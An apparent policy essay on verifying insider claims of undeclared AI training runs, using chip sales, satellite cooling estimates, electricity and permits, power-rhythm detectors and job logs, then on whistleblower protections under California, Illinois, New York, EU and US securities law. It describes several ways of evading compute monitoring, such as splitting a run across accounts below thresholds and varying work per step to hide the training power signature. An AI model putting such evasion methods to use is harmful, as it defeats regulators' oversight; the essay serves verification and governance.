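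The verifier can reduce the risk of exposing the source by using precise details only to decide what to ask for. If the source gives the start time of a run, the regulator can request every job record for that quarter, so the request doesn't single out one log. Facts that many employees know but outsiders don't are also safer to quote. A company may still have given each suspect a different number to trace leaks. The source could guard against this by comparing figures with a colleague, but then the two would no longer be independent witnesses.

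Sources who are identified can lose their jobs. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and broken company policy, but it did not say what the information was, so there is no public evidence that it concerned compute.

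Employers have also become better at finding sources. TIME describes companies and governments installing monitoring software on employees' devices, using AI to look for unusual behaviour, and compartmentalising information. Gibson told GIJN that the people who approach Psst increasingly have only a small part of the information. A small part is harder to check on its own, and if only three people saw it, it may still be enough to identify the source.

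## Testing a claim against chips, power, buildings and money

A verifier needs fewer identifying details from a source if other records can test the claim. The method is to work out what else must be true if the source is right, and then look for it. Suppose an insider reports that a 60 MW hall, missing from public lists and from the company's declaration, holds 40,000 H100-class chips and has spent four months training one model. At 40% utilisation, 120 days (10,368,000 seconds) of training comes to

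40,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 10,368,000 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is 17 times the EU threshold and 1.7 times California's. If utilisation was between 25% and 50%, the total was between 1.0 × 10²⁶ and 2.1 × 10²⁶.

At 40% utilisation, about 24,000 chips would have been enough to reach California's threshold, and about 2,400 enough to reach the EU's. So the records need to show only whether the hall held more than 24,000 chips and whether those chips trained one model, not whether it held exactly 40,000.

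### Whether 60 MW could run 40,000 chips

The verifier can start by checking whether the parts of the claim agree with each other. Scher and Thiergart give 130 MW for 100,000 H100s, so 40,000 would need 52 MW. Their figure comes from the data sheet for Nvidia's server, so it includes the server's own fans but not the network between servers or the building's cooling. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for analysing data centres adds 14% for other computing equipment, giving 59 MW of "IT power". Cooling and electrical losses add another 20–40% at peak, for a total of 71–83 MW.

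The claim therefore fits well if the insider's 60 MW is IT power. If it is the site's total power capacity, this method allows only 29,000 to 34,000 H100s at full load. But Epoch AI's *FAQ* also gives a rougher rule, that a data centre draws about twice the rated power of its chips. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so 40,000 of them would need 56 MW in total. This test would refute a claim of 400,000 H100s in the same hall, but the discrepancy here is too small to refute the claim of 40,000. The verifier should still ask the source which power figure they meant.

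### Chip sales and the largest hidden cluster

Forty thousand H100s would fill 5,000 of Nvidia's eight-chip servers, and someone must have sold them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require chip makers and distributors to hand over several years of sales records. It argues that even classified government programmes probably bought their chips through traceable channels. An invoice can confirm how many chips were sold, but not where they went after a reseller took delivery. Sales records could refute the claim only if they showed that all the company's chips were at other sites.

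*How to Catch a GPU*, a July 2026 paper by Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, uses public estimates of such sales to limit how large a hidden cluster could be. Koopmanschap and Barten examine the facility size at which each way of enforcing an AI agreement stops working: preventing prohibited uses of monitored chips, keeping new chips from going unmonitored, and finding chips already hidden. They conclude that as the compute needed for a violation falls, finding hidden chips is the first of these to become impractical.

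The estimate that at most about a million chips could be hidden starts from the 4.5 million, out of 20.2 million worldwide, that Epoch AI could not link to a named company. Of these, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them known smaller companies. A hidden cluster could reach about a million chips only if one party had collected every untraceable chip in one place.

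The step from 4.5 million to one million is a judgement, with no calculation behind it. The figure of 15.7 million chips with known owners is also uncertain, because nobody tracked individual chips to their owners. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) divides estimated total sales among owners using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and similar sources. It puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25% of the world total, so the 20.2 million must be H100-equivalents and not physical chips. Its estimate for the chips that Google designs itself runs from 3.1 million to 4.5 million, a range of 1.4 million, which is larger than the entire one-million bound.

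Errors of that size have already occurred. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in April it removed about a million H100-equivalents from the "Other" category because it had not subtracted Oracle's chips properly. Smuggling adds more doubt. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025. The top of that range exceeds the bound even without chips hidden elsewhere.

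A more basic problem is that a verifier can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch had located facilities holding only 15% of the world's AI computing capacity when Koopmanschap and Barten used its data. Epoch put its coverage at 46% on 3 December 2026, with a range of 30% to 79%. If the insider's employer bought its chips openly, all 40,000 could be among the 15.7 million and still be in an undeclared hall. The bound limits what a secret owner could have, but it does little to rule out a known owner with a secret building.

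For a single site, though, a million is probably too generous. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, one of the largest it covers, has 1.02 million H100-equivalents. I doubt anyone could build another site that size without it showing up in satellite images. I would treat the bound as a rough estimate of all the chips without a known owner, probably spread over many sites. We can't use it to test the insider's claim, because 40,000 chips are only 0.2% of the total.

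### What each method can find

*How to Catch a GPU* then rates four kinds of evidence by how large a facility must be for each to reveal it. The ratings below assume that nobody has tried to hide the facility, and they give its size in H100-equivalents.

| Method | Access needed | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | None | works | works | fails | fails |
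| Aircraft and drones | Permission to fly over | works | works | partly | fails |
| Electricity records | The utility's cooperation | works | partly | partly | fails |
| Information gathering | Varies | works | works | partly | partly |

Concealment weakens the three physical methods so much that each works only partly at 100,000 and fails at 10,000 and below. The insider's hall is between those sizes, so satellites should find it if its owner built it normally but may well miss it if the owner disguised it.

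The evidence for the 10,000 limit is thin. It comes mainly from one satellite-image classifier, which found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. But cooling is a physical reason to expect a limit around there. A hall with 10,000 H100s covers only about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or chillers, which are unusual on a building that small. A hall with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hotel or supermarket.

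Information gathering, which includes whistleblowers, permits, sales records and intelligence work, is the only method that the table rates as even partly effective at 100 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten say whistleblowers might help to account for chips with no known owner, but they expect small sites to leave fewer traces because fewer people work there. They don't estimate how often insiders would come forward, so the "works" rating for large sites combines existing documents with disclosures that may never happen.

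### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Satellites can't see chips, but they can usually see the equipment that removes the chips' heat. Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling, counts the units and measures features such as the number and diameter of the fans. It has used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat each kind of unit can remove. It then calculates

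IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Dividing the IT power by the power per chip gives the number of chips. At Google's data centre in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, and estimated their capacity at 210.5 MW. The cooling water flow listed in a permit converts to about 212 MW.

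Most estimates are less exact. Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate. Epoch reports that its estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where it learned the true capacity, and between 77% and 118% of the reference value in others. It expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But it adjusted the model using the same reference data, so the model may be less accurate on unfamiliar sites.

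Misidentifying cooling equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch once calculated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The method also doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips.

For the insider's hall, a factor of 1.4 either way means 43–84 MW of IT power, or about 29,000 to 57,000 H100s. That range is just narrow enough to distinguish 40,000 chips from 24,000, but it assumes the chips are H100s, which satellite images can't confirm. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates 199,000 H100-equivalents from 237 MW of IT power, and projects 904,000 from 395 MW in 2028, after Google installs newer chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates only 81,000 from 170 MW at a site in Inner Mongolia. At those ratios, 60 MW would power chips equivalent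 to roughly 50,000, 137,000 or 29,000 H100s, respectively. A technician who has read the chips' model numbers can narrow this range more than a sharper image could, but that part of the estimate then depends on the technician.

Images are especially good at refuting claims about construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with its developer's announcements. On 21 April 2025 the developer said that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the steel seemed to be nearing completion only in August. Similarly, an image showing the insider's hall without a roof in the second month of the supposed run would refute the claim as stated.

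Ordinary images are much less informative once a building is finished. FAS notes that the remaining signs of activity may be little more than cars in the car park. Thermal images can add some information. SatVu says the ones it sells show whether a whole facility or only part of it is active, and which cooling units and substations are under load, though this is a vendor's description of its own product. A warm cooling unit shows only that the machines were working when the satellite passed.

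### Electricity and permits

A 60 MW hall needs a large grid connection or its own power station. If the whole site drew 56–83 MW, it would use 160,000–240,000 MWh in 120 days. A utility's meter should record the electricity to within a few percent, so most of the uncertainty comes from estimating the number of chips from it. A reading of 5 MW would refute the claim unless the site had another source of power.

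A high power reading would confirm a large, steady load, but many sites other than AI data centers have one too. *How to Catch a GPU* cites 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some with a capacity of up to 500 MW, as well as smelters, chip factories and paper mills. A company can also generate its own power instead of buying it from a utility, and Scher and Thiergart point out that reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. Gas turbines are easier to spot. In April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, where, according to FAS, the company had permission for 15.

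Permits can show what a company planned to build. In the United States, data centres normally need an air quality permit for their diesel backup generators, and the application may list the number of generators, the capacity of each and the building plans. Backup capacity often matches the site's peak demand, but the largest sites increasingly have less. Companies also change their plans after getting a permit. For the Abilene site, Epoch AI compared six sources, including permits and cooling equipment, which gave estimates between 139 and 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW.

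Failing to find a permit is weak evidence against the claim, since many local governments don't publish permits online. The hall's absence from Epoch's database is even weaker evidence, because Epoch concentrates on the largest sites. Epoch says that data centres below 100 MW could add up to a significant share of the world's AI compute.

### Company accounts and cloud bills

Epoch estimates that a data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power: $26 billion for servers and networks, and $12 billion for the building, land and power supply. At that rate, the insider's hall would cost about $2.3 billion, including $1.6 billion for servers and networks. Smuggled chips would probably cost more. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) described a smuggler who handled a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 per chip. At that price, 40,000 chips would cost $2 billion.

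These estimates are rough because Epoch applies the same cost per gigawatt to every site. They could still refute the claim if the company had raised only $500 million and had no wealthy partner. At a very large company, $2.3 billion might not appear as a separate item in the accounts. Google's Omaha site has an estimated capital cost of $9 billion. A joint venture or an outside investor could also own the building, so the cost might not be in the developer's accounts.

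Trade statistics can reveal smuggling without identifying the buyer. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the whole gap were H100 servers at the smuggler's price, it would represent about 64,000 chips. That makes a hall of 40,000 smuggled chips more plausible, but it gives no reason to think the chips went to the particular hall in the claim.

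If the company rented the chips, the cloud provider's records would be much more specific. Using 40,000 chips for 120 days comes to 115 million chip-hours, which would cost about $230 million at $2 per chip-hour. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) says that providers already record the hardware each customer requests, how long the customer uses it, how much energy it consumes and how much data moves in and out. Some also record how busy the chips are. Providers don't collect the customer's code or data, so their records show the amount of computing more reliably than its purpose.

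A customer could hide the total by splitting the run. For example, it could divide 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP into 17 consecutive jobs of about a week each, all just under the EU threshold, and run each job from a different account. Each job would resume training the model where the previous one stopped. Seferis and Fist think that providers could detect this by combining their records, but the method assumes that providers report large jobs to each other or to a central body, which happens only partially today.

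### The 60 MW claim, record by record

The table shows how each record could affect a verifier's belief in the claim.

| Record | Raises belief | Lowers belief | Changes little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | 5,000 eight-chip servers delivered before the run | Records that place all the company's chips elsewhere | No match in public sales estimates |
| Satellite images | Cooling for 43–84 MW, finished before the run | A building site, or cooling for 5 MW | No entry in a public database |
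| Thermal images | Most cooling units warm on many dates | Cold units on many dates | One warm image |
| Electricity | 160,000–240,000 MWh in 120 days | A tenth of that, with no generators on site | No grid connection at a site with its own turbines |
| Permits | Backup generators for about 60 MW | Plans for an ordinary warehouse | No permit online |
| Accounts or cloud bills | About $2.3 billion spent, or 115 million chip-hours rented | A budget far too small for either | No separate entry in a very large company's accounts |
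| Job logs | One job on most of the chips for 120 days | Complete logs of many unrelated jobs | Extracts chosen by the company |
| Site inspection | About 40,000 H100s in place | A hall too small to hold them | An empty hall months later |

A site inspection gives the most accurate chip count, because inspectors can read serial numbers and count the racks. Its main weakness is that a company with enough warning can move the chips. Baker and colleagues suggest using security cameras to detect this and checking buildings for hidden rooms. But even an exact count would only show what is in the hall on the day of the visit. Most of the other records have a similar limitation, and only the job logs show directly what the chips were doing.

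### Why capacity is easier to confirm than use

Suppose that, after hearing from the insider, the verifier thinks there is a 50% chance that the hall exists as described. If it does, there is a 30% chance that it trained one model for four months, because it might instead have served customers or run experiments. The whole claim then has a 15% chance of being true. A satellite image showing the right amount of cooling might be 50 times more likely if the hall exists than if it doesn't. The image would raise the probability that the hall exists to 98%, but the probability of the whole claim only to 29%. Further images could not raise it above 30%.

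A job log that was 10 times more likely if the run took place than if it didn't would raise the probability of the whole claim from 29% to about 80%. These numbers are invented, but the limit applies to any evidence that shows only capacity.

An undeclared training run in a known data centre is an extreme case of this. Everyone already agrees that the building, chips and power supply exist, and all three would look the same if the company had used them to serve customers. The company's job logs should show what the chips were used for, but the company controls the logs and could edit them. A verifier can compare the logs with the electricity meter. If the logs show no activity in a week when the hall drew 50 MW, they are incomplete. If the company has recorded training as customer traffic, however, an ordinary meter reading won't reveal it.

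A faster power meter might reveal training. In most large training runs, all the chips compute at the same time and then exchange results before starting the next step, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that tracks this rhythm even as its speed drifts. On simulated data, with at least two meter readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs and gave a false alarm in 1% of cases. That is a likelihood ratio of about 96, so a detection would raise the probability that a site is training a model from 5% to 83%.

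Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step was effective. At its strongest, it hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detection method still caught at least 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale tests, hiding training this way also took 93–267% more compute to produce an equally good model. The main uncertainty is whether the results will hold in real data centres, where other equipment and jobs share the power supply.

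Other researchers have measured real chips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the power draw of one Nvidia H200 in 930 five-second samples. They could distinguish training from inference (running a finished model) and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models their classifier had not seen. But they took 10 million readings a second from a single chip, which would be much harder on 40,000. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses data that the chips report about themselves, and 59 of its 152 workloads are training jobs disguised as something else. A verifier who relied on such data would need to know that the operator had not altered it.

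None of these devices can detect a run that finished before anyone installed them. Utilities often record electricity use only every 15 or 30 minutes, so old bills won't show the rhythm either. The devices also detect any training, including training the company may have declared at the same site. To prove the violation, the verifier would still have to show which model the chips trained and how much compute it used.

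*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes putting devices on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world to record a short code calculated from all the traffic. An auditor could later choose a past period and require the company to send the original data to a secure facility, where it would be checked against the code. The code doesn't reveal the data, but a mismatch would show that the company had sent different data. An insider who remembered which week a hidden model left the cluster could tell the auditor which period to choose.

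Without such a system, a verifier investigating a past run has to rely on the company's logs and more witnesses. A second technician would add little, because both would know about the same hall. A cluster manager who saw one job occupy the chips for four months, or an engineer who worked on the model, would provide evidence of how the chips were used, which the physical records lack.

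## Legal protection for people who report a company's compute

A cluster manager who tells a regulator that one job has occupied 40,000 chips for four months could lose their career. Most whistleblower laws protect people who report a violation of the law or a serious danger to the public, and using a lot of compute is not in itself either one. An employee who reveals a hidden run is therefore protected only if the company had a duty to disclose the run, hiding it broke some other law, or the run created a danger that a whistleblower law covers.

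In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the signatories objected to broad confidentiality agreements and pointed out that the usual whistleblower laws protect reports of lawbreaking, while much of what worried them was legal.

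### Where companies have a duty to report compute

The clearest duty comes from the EU AI Act, which requires providers to notify the Commission within two weeks when a model passes 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. This duty can apply before a training run ends if the provider already knows that the model will pass the threshold. Providers must also record the compute in technical documentation, which the Commission's AI Office can demand. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking these rules or answering a request with false information.

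These duties concern models that a company puts on the EU market, and the Act exempts research and development done before then. A company that trained a model only for its own researchers in California could argue that it owed the Commission nothing. If it meant to sell the model in Europe later, the duty would probably arise during training, but an engineer on the cluster may not know about the sales plans.

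The United States had a comparable rule for about 15 months. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to make companies report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also required owners of any single-site cluster with a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, about that of 100,000 H100s, to report the cluster's location and total computing power. The order would have covered both the run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the earlier worked example and the site where it took place. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

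State legislators later adopted the order's threshold without its reporting duty. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a law firm's briefing, notes that the 10²⁶ figure in Illinois' new law matches the one in the order. California's SB 53 uses the same figure to determine which companies have duties, but doesn't require any of them to report how much compute they used. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in a database of AI laws, lists what a developer must publish when it releases a frontier model, including the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large frontier developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish summaries of their risk assessments.

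A company that hides a training run can still violate SB 53 indirectly. It becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than 10²⁶ operations. If it has more than $500 million in revenue and has not published a safety framework, it is in violation at that point. If it has published one, it breaks the law if it skips tests that the framework promises, or if it leaves the model out of the summaries of risks from internal use it must regularly send to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It also may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but a false FLOP figure would break this rule only if it made such a statement misleading.

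LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research institute, found that the only publicly known frontier developers on 26 January 2026 were OpenAI and xAI, and that only OpenAI was a large one. Other companies may well have passed 10²⁶ operations without publishing the number. Their employees would need to know the company's compute to tell whether SB 53 applied to it.

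Illinois has gone slightly further with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Under the engrossed bill, an earlier text than the one he signed, a large frontier developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing an annual disclosure statement. The statement must give the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but nothing about compute, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. A company that secretly trained its first frontier model in Illinois without filing would therefore break this rule, but a company that had already filed could secretly train a second model without breaking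 it.

The bill also requires an independent audit every year from 2028. Auditors would have access to all the material they reasonably need to judge whether the company has followed the safety rules. They might find a hidden model this way, although checking compute is not part of their task. New York's RAISE Act, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the same template. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as sharing core definitions and thresholds.

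### Who California protects

California's general whistleblower law, Section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, long predates SB 53. It bars employers from retaliating against employees who report a suspected violation of the law to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee may be wrong, as long as they had reasonable cause to believe the law was broken. SB 53 preserves this right for violations of its own rules, so every employee of a frontier developer is protected from retaliation for telling the state's Attorney General that the company skipped a promised test.

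SB 53 also lets a smaller group, "covered employees", report a danger that breaks no law. These are employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include the theft of a model's parameters and the loss of control of a model, where these cause specified kinds of harm. LawAI considers the definition of a covered employee ambiguous. It could include anyone with a role in information security, because they help to prevent theft, or only the staff who work on catastrophic risks, and a court may have to decide. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, San Francisco Public Press, 2025) traces the restriction to late amendments.

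For reports about compute, the restriction seems to select the wrong people. A cluster manager may not qualify, because the job may involve no responsibility for safety incidents, and a safety tester who clearly qualifies may never see a job log. There is still a case for the restriction, since people who assess risks for a living are likely to make better-informed reports.

The danger must also be "specific and substantial" and come from a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Training a large model in secret doesn't meet that test by itself, but it might if internal tests had shown that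 the model could help make such a weapon and managers had gone ahead without safeguards. The employee then wouldn't have to show that training had used more than 10²⁶ operations, because this part of the law covers any foundation model made by a frontier developer.

Contractors are the largest group excluded from California's whistleblower protections. LawAI notes that the Labor Code covers only employees whose contracts fall under California law, although AI companies often use contractors for safety testing and sometimes for management. A contractor who worked full-time for one company for years might persuade a court that they were an employee.

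### Proving retaliation

An employee with a legal right to speak may still struggle to prove why they were dismissed. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that retaliation is almost impossible to prove in a case like this. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and that uncertainty alone could discourage colleagues from speaking.

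SB 53 makes retaliation cases easier for employees to win. The employee only has to show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues and can make the company pay the legal fees of an employee who wins.

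The state's own penalties are small compared with the cost of a large secret training run. A large frontier developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, but LawAI puts the fine for retaliating against a whistleblower at no more than $10,000. If chip time costs $2 an hour, using 100,000 chips for 90 days costs about $432 million. Lawsuits by employees are therefore probably a stronger deterrent.

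Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates on what the company has done about each report. The company must share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, but it doesn't have to show a report to an officer or director accused in it. Using this channel to report a hidden training run may still alert the people responsible for it. SB 53 does not forbid a company from trying to identify the author of an anonymous report, which may be easy if few people knew about the run.

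Reports to the Attorney General are exempt from California's public records law, but LawAI found no requirement that the state keep the whistleblower's identity confidential. SB 53 does not expressly protect people who go to the press, even about an imminent danger. It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, which could matter for classified work.

### Other states

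Illinois copied most of California's wording, including the definition of a covered employee. According to BillTrack50, a service that summarises legislation, the act also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to protect good-faith reports of violations. That should help employees outside the safety team, but they would still need a violation to report.

New York's general law is broader than California's. It protects contractors as well as employees, and it covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if the employer has broken no law. LawAI points out that a significant danger to a single person can be enough in New York, whereas a covered employee in California who reported a risk of 49 deaths would not meet the catastrophic-risk threshold. In New York, people are normally expected to try to tell their employer before they go to the authorities,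 with exceptions such as when they reasonably believe the employer will destroy evidence.

### The EU's broader protection

The EU protects more people than any of these states. Its Whistleblower Directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, extends to former employees, the self-employed, shareholders and volunteers. It also covers people who work for contractors, subcontractors and suppliers, so it would include the technicians and chip sellers who know most about a secret data centre. The directive also protects relatives and colleagues who might suffer retaliation.

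A whistleblower must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach. They can go directly to the authorities without telling their employer. If they later suffer a detriment, such as demotion, the employer must prove it had other reasons. No contract can waive these rights, and a report that meets the directive's conditions does not count as unlawful disclosure of a trade secret.

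The directive can also protect someone who talks to a journalist, if they first reported to the authorities and nobody took appropriate action within three months, or six in more complicated cases. They can skip that step if there is an imminent danger to the public, or if an official report would risk retaliation or have little chance of success. Without these exceptions, an engineer who reported a 90-day training run on its first day would have to wait until the run was over before talking to a journalist.

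The AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously, in any official EU language, and exchange messages with officials through a secure inbox. The directive protects people who report to EU bodies on the same terms as those who report to national authorities, so a worker in Dublin or Paris could use the tool to report an unnotified training run.

A worker in San Francisco is in a weaker position. Member states apply the directive through their own national laws, and someone fired by an American company in California probably could not use them. California's general law might not help either, because it protects reports of violations of federal, state or local law, and the AI Act is none of these. Suppose an American company planned to sell its model in Europe and met every Californian requirement, but failed to notify the Commission. An engineer at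 the company's California office who had good evidence of the violation might have no protection under European or American law for reporting it. This matters because several leading developers have their headquarters and much of their staff in California.

### When investors were misled

Securities law may help when AI law doesn't. A company that lies to investors about its compute may commit fraud even if it had no duty to disclose the figure. To make its engineers look exceptionally efficient, a developer might claim that it trained its model on 2,000 chips when it used 20,000. If the false figure would matter to a reasonable investor, an insider could report it to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US securities law. The antifraud rules cover private companies that sell shares as well as listed ones.

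A company that says nothing about its compute is usually not committing fraud. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue under the main antifraud rule over a pure omission, only over a false statement or a half-truth. Most developers don't publish their training compute, so the ruling leaves most hidden runs outside securities law. That would change if a company told investors that its largest run was on hold while the run continued.

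The Dodd-Frank Act bars employers, including private companies, from retaliating against people who report suspected securities violations to the SEC. It doesn't protect someone who has told only their manager. At a listed company, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects internal reports and can cover contractors' staff. Companies that sell services to the federal government also risk lawsuits under the False Claims Act. An insider can sue on the government's behalf and may receive part of any money recovered, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). An undisclosed training run would be grounds for such a suit only if the company had lied about it in connection with a government payment.

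### Trade secrets and non-disclosure agreements

A company's chip count and training methods can be trade secrets, and anyone who reveals them risks a lawsuit or even prosecution. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people, including contractors, immunity from federal and state trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer could therefore show job logs to a lawyer and ask whether a training run was illegal before deciding whether to report it.

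The immunity requires a suspected violation, so it doesn't cover an employee who only thinks the public should know how large a training run was. It also doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or foreign officials, so it wouldn't protect an American who writes to the EU's AI Office. Nor does it excuse breaking into a system to get documents. It applies only to trade-secret claims, so the company could still try to sue for breach of a non-disclosure agreement, although American courts are often reluctant to enforce such agreements against people who report crimes to the authorities.

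Some agreements have gone well beyond protecting secrets. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Sayidali and colleagues say his refusal put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk, and that OpenAI backed down only after press coverage.

In July of that year, whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that the company had required staff to get its consent before giving information to federal authorities and to waive their right to whistleblower awards. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process.

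If the allegations were accurate, the agreements probably broke an SEC rule that forbids impeding anyone from contacting the agency about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, another private company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing staff waive whistleblower awards. The rule concerns communications with the SEC, so it doesn't give employees a general right to discuss compute. SB 53 separately bars frontier developers from using contracts to stop covered employees from making the reports it protects.

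An unenforceable clause can still keep people quiet, because few employees will pay a lawyer to find out whether their contract is valid. In his office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Senator Chuck Grassley, who has proposed a federal law on the subject, says that AI companies' alleged use of restrictive agreements discourages disclosures even to Congress.

### Three people who know about the same run

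Suppose a large developer based in San Francisco has published a safety framework and files all the required documents. It then uses 100,000 chips at a contractor's site in Texas to train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The company uses the model internally, skips a safety test that its framework requires, and tells investors that the Texas chips are serving customers. Using this much compute breaks no American rule, but skipping the test violates SB 53, and the statement to investors may be fraud.

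A safety researcher in San Francisco knows that the test never happened. She is a covered employee under almost any reading of SB 53 and can report the missing test to the Attorney General, a federal authority or her manager. If she has reasonable cause to believe that the model poses a catastrophic danger, she can report the danger even if she is wrong about the test. She doesn't need to know how many chips the run used, so her report could start an investigation without showing how large the run was.

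A procurement officer who ordered the servers knows what they cost and when they arrived, but he probably isn't a covered employee. If he knows only that the company bought 100,000 chips and never announced them, he has no violation to report, and California's law gives him little protection. But if he happens to see the investor presentation, which is unrelated to his job, and realises that it contradicts an internal budget that assigns all the chips to training, he can safely report suspected fraud to the SEC.

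The technician in Texas, who works for the contractor, has counted the racks and seen the steady power load. He has the best physical evidence of the three but the least legal protection. SB 53 doesn't cover him, and Texas offers private-sector workers little beyond the right not to be fired for refusing to commit a crime. Dodd-Frank would bar his employer from punishing him for reporting to the SEC, but he is unlikely to know what the developer told its investors. Even if the contractor treated him well, the developer could ask it to send someone else to service its machines.

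| Who receives the report | Safety researcher, San Francisco | Procurement officer, San Francisco | Contractor's technician, Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Attorney General | Protected for the missing test or a catastrophic danger | Protected if he reasonably suspects a violation | Not protected |
| SEC | Protected if she reasonably suspects fraud | Protected once he reasonably suspects fraud | Protected in principle, but probably has no evidence of fraud |
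| EU AI Office | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| A journalist | Generally not protected | Generally not protected | Generally not protected |

If all three worked in the EU and the company had illegally failed to notify the Commission, the directive would protect each of them for telling the AI Office. The technician would gain the most, and the directive would cover him even though he works for a contractor. He would still need reasonable grounds to think there had been a breach, which means knowing or suspecting that the company had not notified the Commission, and he couldn't learn that from a chip count alone.

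Because of these differences, the California Attorney General is most likely to hear first from the researcher, whose evidence concerns safety testing. To establish how much compute the company used, investigators would need the officer's invoices and the technician's account of the site, and they would probably have to ask for both.

### Bills before Congress

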